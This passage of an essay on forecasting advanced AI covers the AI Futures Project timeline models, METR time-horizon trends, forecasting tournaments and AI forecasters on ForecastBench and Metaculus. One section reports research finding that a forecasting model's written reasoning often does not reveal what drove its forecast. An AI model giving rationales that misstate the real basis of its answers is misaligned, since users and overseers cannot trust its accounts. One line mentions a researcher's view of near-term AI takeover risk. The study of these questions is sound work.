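Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the idea of acceleration. Someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills for a year-long one, so later doublings may be easier. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 3%.

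Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected an even more capable AI to arrive in 2027, which would make both dates too late.

### Which inputs drive the newer models

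At the end of 2025, the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the parameter that governs whether METR's trend accelerates could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

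The group had similar doubts about relying on time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, its favourite, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, so

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

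Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The first row of the table uses these, and each other row changes one input to a value mentioned in the same update.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
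| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The largest uncertainty is how much AI already helps engineers. An uplift of 1.04 was roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on an experiment by METR that probably attracted too few people who found AI useful. The figure of 4 came from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may have overestimated how much AI helped them. The two figures give dates more than two and a half years apart. A better experiment on today's engineers could therefore improve the forecast more than further argument about how capable the Automated Coder would have to be.

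Kokotajlo was impressed that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so the forecasts could share most of their errors. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices.

Kwa built a model with only eight parameters to see whether more complexity was necessary. It assumes that human researchers are the bottleneck, so if AI automates a fraction *f* of the work, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The odds of automation, *f*/(1 − *f*), rise as AI becomes more capable. The model's median date for 99% automation was late 2032.

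One of its inputs is how much more "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, it takes to automate the next part of the work. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% would take between about 4.5 and 67 times as much. Going from 50% to 99% would then take between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. If effective compute kept growing thirteenfold a year, as the model assumes for early 2026, this would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. (The full model lets growth change over time.)

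The simpler model pointed in the same general direction as the complex one, and Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. The simpler model provides less independent support than the agreement suggests, because many of its inputs were educated guesses borrowed from other timeline models. It also probably could not have been tested on past data, since AI had automated very little AI research before 2025.

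### How far the authors' dates have moved

The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for increasingly capable AI. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
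| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Ten doublings would then take 40 months instead of 55. He also cut the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change, a judgment about what the milestone requires, shortens the timeline by another six months.

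The November revision was larger. In April Lifland had expected an Automated Coder in mid-2030, but in November he expected the more demanding milestone in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

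Three months earlier, their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. If a rival model had given it a 40% chance, the report should shift the odds by at least ten to one in the rival's favour, assuming the estimate is right. The group considered several reasons why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

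It also kept using the model, after discarding the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and a later date when they also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the remaining simulations were selected to match the latest evidence, the match does not show that the model will be right about 2027.

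The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's part in it would be about 1.2, the same as the group's figure for May, and most of the surprise would disappear.

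Other people changed their views at the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. He also notes that many people remain sceptical. Much of this agreement came from reading the same report, so it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

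### Scoring nearer forecasts

The best evidence from scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

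| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each result counts as an event that happened, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, all four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

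Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In these examples the superforecasters always expected less change than the experts, so they were more accurate only when progress was slow.

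LEAP provides more recent evidence. Its second set of questions went to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares some of its forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
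| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon for 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

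Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical forecaster did even worse. He attributes part of his own error to treating a rise in score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the curve that progress usually follows it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd selected these items himself, and they favour fast-moving measures. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Accuracy about test scores may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy about timelines that depend on AI replacing workers.

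The largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, another survey of over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 estimate despite another year of progress. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

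### Months of debate

The 2022 tournament tested whether forecasters who disagree this much would learn from one another, and months of discussion barely brought the experts and superforecasters closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the two groups argued in teams from June to October, with incentives to write persuasive explanations. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

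The institute tried again with a smaller group in 2023 and published the results in 2024. In this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent several weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio of the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210.

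The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best ones they found, such as an independent evaluator finding dangerous abilities in a model, would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two sides. The sides were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, so some of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful.

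Past accuracy does not give an outsider an easy way to choose between the camps either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. But with only 38 resolved questions, several of them about unrelated subjects such as carbon capture, a modest link between good forecasts about AI and one of the two views would be easy to miss.

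### Detailed reasoning or a simple trend

This record can be read as favouring detailed reasoning. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme in 2025. By August 2026 the group put the figure at 70% to 90%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. The AI experts in the tournament also forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did. Always predicting no change would have missed all four results in the table.

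The grade depends on the method, though. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The scenario was also too slow in places. In it, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. With so many scenarios in circulation, at least one was likely to look good by luck, so the accuracy of this one's later predictions is a better test than the fact that it was singled out as a success.

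On the other reading, simple trend lines did as well as the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still not reliably better than the rule. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule.

For AI, extending the recent trend would also have been more accurate than much of the reasoning about when that trend would change. Todd blames his early errors partly on placing his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. Cotra made a similar compromise when she raised her forecast to 24 hours. Her adjustment appears to have been in the right direction but too small, which corresponds to a *k* above 1 in the break-even condition. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow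 in 2026 or 2027.

Some forecasts that the trend would bend upwards have also been wrong. Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, including the possibility of an eight-hour time horizon by August. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but there was no such jump.

Extending a trend line still requires judgment. In January 2026, a forecaster starting from a five-hour horizon would have predicted about 16 hours by the end of the year using the seven-month doubling time, or 40 hours using a four-month one. Choosing between them required an opinion about whether the recent, faster pace would last. Converting either forecast into a date for advanced AI also requires an opinion about which tasks matter.

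To compare reasoning fairly with trend extrapolation, forecasters would have to record in advance both the trend they would follow and their reasons for departing from it. Existing records rarely separate the two, so they cannot show how often the departures helped.

### Where the dated forecasts stand

None of the main timelines had resolved by late 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
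|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | 2047 for every task, 2116 for every occupation | Open, but the estimate for a Millennium problem appears to have been over 20 years too late |
| Cotra's 2020 model | About 2050 | Open; Cotra moved the date to about 2040 in 2022 |
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research during 2027 | Slightly behind schedule in August |
| Kwa's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 | Open |
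| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Open, conditional on no major slowdown |

Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved far from her first model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That timeline depends on the compounding assumption and is not necessarily her median forecast.

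The 2022 tournament will provide more evidence in 2030, when its next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 can be checked sooner, unless a slowdown voids it.

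## Using AI forecasters on questions about advanced AI

People can now ask an AI forecaster when advanced AI will arrive. These forecasters are usually scaffolds that search for evidence and average the answers of several language models. How much to trust their answer depends on how well they forecast events whose outcomes people can check, and on whether that skill extends to such an unusual question.

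### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark's live test. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning and produce a final answer. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

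Metaculus's tournaments compare a team of ten bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
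|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%, which could easily be due to chance (Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the result does not prove that the two teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

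People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that people took the first two places in one Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a bot led the summer Cup on August 20 and that AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, so he has an interest in bots doing well, but the standings are public.

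### Is the ForecastBench comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared 2026 AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had also hardly updated their answers and had worked largely alone, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

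Metaculus's test avoids most of these problems. Metaculus says that its professionals had three days for each question in the spring and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, and that the bots could see neither the forecasts nor the comments. Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals still led "by a large margin". That was true in 2024 and 2025 but not in either season of 2026.

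Another objection is that models may be copying forecasts they are given. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the prompts for these questions include the current price or crowd forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price. The table uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, on which higher is better.

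| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The prices therefore don't explain why Cassi caught up with the superforecasters. Copying the prices would also have given Cassi a much lower score than it got. But of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

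Cassi and the superforecasters both pass an uncorrected test. Dominus considers it fair to leave the test uncorrected because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. But the institute singled out Cassi for its high score on many of the same questions, so luck may have helped it get noticed.

The scores mostly show how much a forecaster can improve on a good crowd estimate, and are weaker evidence of how well it forecasts without one. Without a market price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%, although they also lacked the search tools that Cassi uses. A question about superhuman AI in 2035 has no comparably reliable market price to start from.

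Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. For example, they put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The sample is small because the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year.

The results suggest that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

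### Long horizons and fast change

A forecaster can do well on short-term questions even if she has the trend wrong. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months, but she thinks it doubles every five. After four months her forecast will be only 13% too low, which is hard to notice given the uncertainty in the measurements. After four years it will be too low by a factor of five. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) similarly argued that excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

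Habits that work on ordinary questions may also fail on questions about AI. Metaculus's standard prompt tells models that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most Metaculus questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved "no". But it is less suited to questions about AI test scores, which have been rising fast.

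Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists AI progress as one of the main open problems for AI forecasters. That summer, leading human forecasters and AI systems both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI solved one within months. Such misses fit the wider record, in which superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Still, one surprise is weak evidence, and Alexander reports that some experts see nothing unusual in these misses. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

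Superforecasters have a poor record on questions about AI. If an AI system matches them on elections and share prices, that would be a better reason to trust its forecast about a central bank than its forecast about superhuman coders.

### Conditional questions and questions that never resolve

Many questions about advanced AI are conditional, such as whether it will arrive by 2030 if governments impose a pause. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement, and the institute was preparing a new test.

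Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not show the effect of a policy. In an invented example, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and governments are more likely to impose a pause when progress is fast. Years with a pause would therefore also tend to be years of rapid progress.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of advanced AI by 2030 with a pause | 50% | 10% |
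| Chance of advanced AI by 2030 without one | 80% | 20% |

A pause lowers the chance of advanced AI in both columns. Imposing a pause regardless of the speed of progress would lower the overall chance from 50% to 30%. Yet the correct conditional forecast is 40% both with and without a pause, because pauses happen mostly when progress is fast. A policymaker who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that a pause has no effect.

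The remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for fast and slow progress, and for any other factor that affects both the policy and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a model. The model would still give the wrong answer if it left out an important factor or consistently misjudged one.

The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real pause. The experiment could show whether models distinguish causes from correlations, but not whether they understand how governments or AI companies behave.

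Some questions may never resolve. People may still disagree in 2035 about whether an AI counts as "generally intelligent", and a forecast about the effects of a pause can't be scored if the pause never happens. Such questions provide no feedback, so a model trained on resolved questions will have learned mainly from events with clear rules and early deadlines, but it can still produce a precise-looking number for a vague question.

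### Models with the same errors

Asking several models is less useful if they were trained on the same texts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and neglected how correlated different models' errors are.

The paper also notes that many people may privately consult the same AI system. A survey of a thousand experts could then seem to collect a thousand independent opinions when much of the agreement came from one model. A survey could ask whether respondents had used AI before answering, and which system, but it would be better to record their own forecasts before they consult an AI.

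A model's training text was written before the model existed, so it mostly describes weaker AI. Unless the model looks up recent results before forecasting systems like itself, it may underestimate what current models can do and extend the trend from an outdated starting point.

### A direct test on machine learning experiments

In the most direct test so far, models predicted the results of AI research. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Half of the changes were meant to improve performance and half to worsen it. The researchers then ran the experiments. Five models, including some of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, predicted the new score from the code and a description of each change.

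Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the five models, predicting the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas. Its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the actual results, compared with between 13% and 41% for the other four models. In a simple statistical model, picking the idea that Opus ranked highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

The researchers also concluded that every model underestimated large changes. When performance improved by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus had predicted about 1.2 on average. But even an ideal forecaster would underestimate large changes, because she cannot know in advance which ideas will do exceptionally well. To find out whether predictions are too small, we should instead look at all the cases where a model predicted a change of a given size and compare the actual changes with that prediction.

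The reported figures imply that for each standard deviation of change Opus predicted, the actual change averaged 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, standard deviations. Its predictions were therefore slightly too large, and the best share to keep, *k*, was about 0.8 for Opus and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other models. The same caution applies to lists of AI results that surprised forecasters, since the largest surprises will make even a good forecaster look too timid. It does not apply to the superforecasters' misses in the 2022 tournament, because those results covered every resolved question about AI tests.

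More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, shared variance rose from 35% to 49% for Opus 5.5, from 31% to 41% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 28% to 38% for GPT-6 Astra. Shared variance hardly changed for the two weaker models. The improvement was clearly larger than chance for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

Extra reasoning also appeared to improve forecasts of world events in Metaculus's spring tournament. In eight pairs of bots, each using the same model at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, the bot at the higher setting always scored better. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 points per question at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the higher setting would win all eight comparisons about once in 256 tries. The pairs were not fully independent,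 because they answered the same questions. The result is still stronger evidence for extra reasoning than the earlier experiments with older models provided.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own ideas. A model's forecasts for its own proposals were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models' predictions, well within the margin of error. This is reassuring about one kind of bias, but predicting whether a change will help a program recognise dogs is very different from predicting when AI will automate research, which also depends on money, computing power and politics.

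### People who forecast with an AI assistant

A person could also use AI for advice and make the final forecast herself. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this in November 2023 with 991 people and six numerical questions, such as how many commercial flights would operate on December 31. Some people could consult a GPT-4-Turbo model that had been told to forecast like a superforecaster. Others got the same model, but told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a much weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

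The table gives the average error, in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. Lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both assistants that gave forecasts reduced errors, by 24% and 28%. The assistant with better instructions had a clear advantage only when the researchers excluded a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which they decided to do after seeing the data.

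It is surprising that the bad assistant helped people, because its own forecasts were poor. When asked directly how many AI papers would appear online in December, it gave a figure more than four times too high, yet people who used it did better on that question than the control group. Most people have little idea of such numbers, so even a rough estimate may have kept them from making much larger errors. An expert on AI timelines would probably benefit less, and an overconfident assistant could do more harm.

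*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested whether people improve on a model's own forecasts, which the trial did not do. Models and people ranked live projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter by how well they expected each to do. The human evaluators' rankings correlated with the results at 0.04 to 0.45, and no team of people and AI beat the best model alone. Adding a weaker forecaster improves an average only if their errors differ enough from those of the other forecasters.

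*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts meant to create such differences, and uses expert and AI forecasts on 181 ForecastBench questions. One prompt instructs the model to predict whether people's forecasts are too high or too low and adjust its own in the opposite direction. If people forecast 10% and the model estimates 30%, it would give 50% so that the average is 30%. But this works only if the model's 30% estimate is good, in which case the forecaster could use that estimate directly.

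### Why a fluent rationale is weak evidence

An AI forecaster can write a persuasive page on why superhuman AI will arrive in 2029. The page may contain useful evidence without describing what determined the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues found in forced-answer experiments that models often settle on an answer before reasoning. They also tested whether a model's reasoning describes what determined its forecast. They removed news articles one at a time from the prompt of the smaller of their two forecasting models and compared its probability and reasoning before and after each removal.

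Removing an article moved the average forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles, so a reader could not have told from the reasoning that the missing article mattered.

Some of those 460 shifts may have been random, because each average came from only three runs. If single forecasts typically varied by five points from run to run, two such averages would differ by more than five points about a fifth of the time even with identical articles. The 23% figure is therefore uncertain, and it comes from one small model.

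The model was more transparent about its use of false evidence. When the researchers added a fabricated article to each of 489 questions, the model followed and cited the article 81% of the time, and followed it without mentioning it in only 2.5% of cases. That transparency is useful, but the model was also very easy to mislead, and a rationale that accurately names its source can still be worthless if the source is false.

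The researchers could use the model's internal activity to predict, about 84% of the time, which way its forecast had moved. Users of commercial models usually can't do this, but they can repeat the removal test. If the rationale for an AI forecast prominently cites a report that AI is speeding up research, the user can delete the report, run the forecast several times, and see whether the average changes. If it doesn't, the report was not important to the forecast.

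### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will soon complete software projects that take an expert a year. The figures in this example, including those for AI's current abilities, are invented.

At the end of 2026, she writes a rule that the question resolves "yes" if METR publishes a 50% time horizon of at least 2,000 hours for any AI model by December 31, 2028. METR might run out of sufficiently long tasks, especially if AI improves quickly. Cancelling the question in that case would exclude many of the futures in which the answer is "yes", so she names three people to judge the question if METR stops publishing the measure.

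She writes down her own forecast, then gives an AI model the rule and a fixed set of notes. She asks for a probability without any reasoning in five separate sessions, and has the model reason first in five more.

| | Five answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24%, 28%, 30%, 32%, 36% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Reasoned | 35%, 45%, 55%, 60%, 80% | 55% | 17 points |

The reasoned answers vary much more, so she would learn little from any one of them. The averages differ by 25 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so random variation between runs probably does not explain it. All five reasoned answers could still share a mistake. Most of them argue that AI is speeding up AI research, so she removes the article that supports this claim and runs the model five more times. The average falls to 40%, so much of the increase depends on that article.

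She then calculates a trend baseline. The best current model has a horizon of 31 hours, so it would take six doublings to reach about 2,000 hours. With 24 months left, the horizon has to double at least every four months. Her central estimate from past data is 4.5 months, which is typically off by a factor of 1.3. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed, the chance of a doubling time of four months or less is about 33%.

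The reasoned average is 22 points above this baseline. On 60 earlier questions about AI, she recorded both a trend baseline and a reasoned forecast, and the best share of the difference to keep was 0.4. Her forecast is therefore

33% + 0.4 × 22 points ≈ 42%.

Sixty questions give only a rough estimate of that share, so she also reports a range from 37% (keeping 0.2 of the difference) to 51% (keeping 0.8). She would have less reason to trust the 0.4 if her record came from elections instead of AI, since forecasters' adjustments to recent AI trends have sometimes been too small.

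Finally, she looks for questions that will resolve soon and for which the trend and the reasoning give different forecasts. If the old trend continues, the horizon will be about 78 hours in mid-2027. If AI's help with research has cut the doubling time to three months, it will be about 124 hours. So she asks whether METR will publish a horizon of at least 100 hours by then. She gives this a 70% chance if the 2028 question will resolve "yes" and a 30% chance if it will resolve "no". Her 2028 forecast would rise from 42% to about 63% if METR publishes such a horizon, and fall to about 24% if it doesn't.

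Time horizons may not capture judgment, so she adds a question on whether METR's staff will find any AI-designed test of AI useful by the end of 2027. For each short-range question, she records the trend baseline or base rate, the direct answer and the reasoned answer. As the questions resolve, she compares the Brier scores of these three forecasts and recalculates what share of the reasoning to keep in her 2028 forecast.
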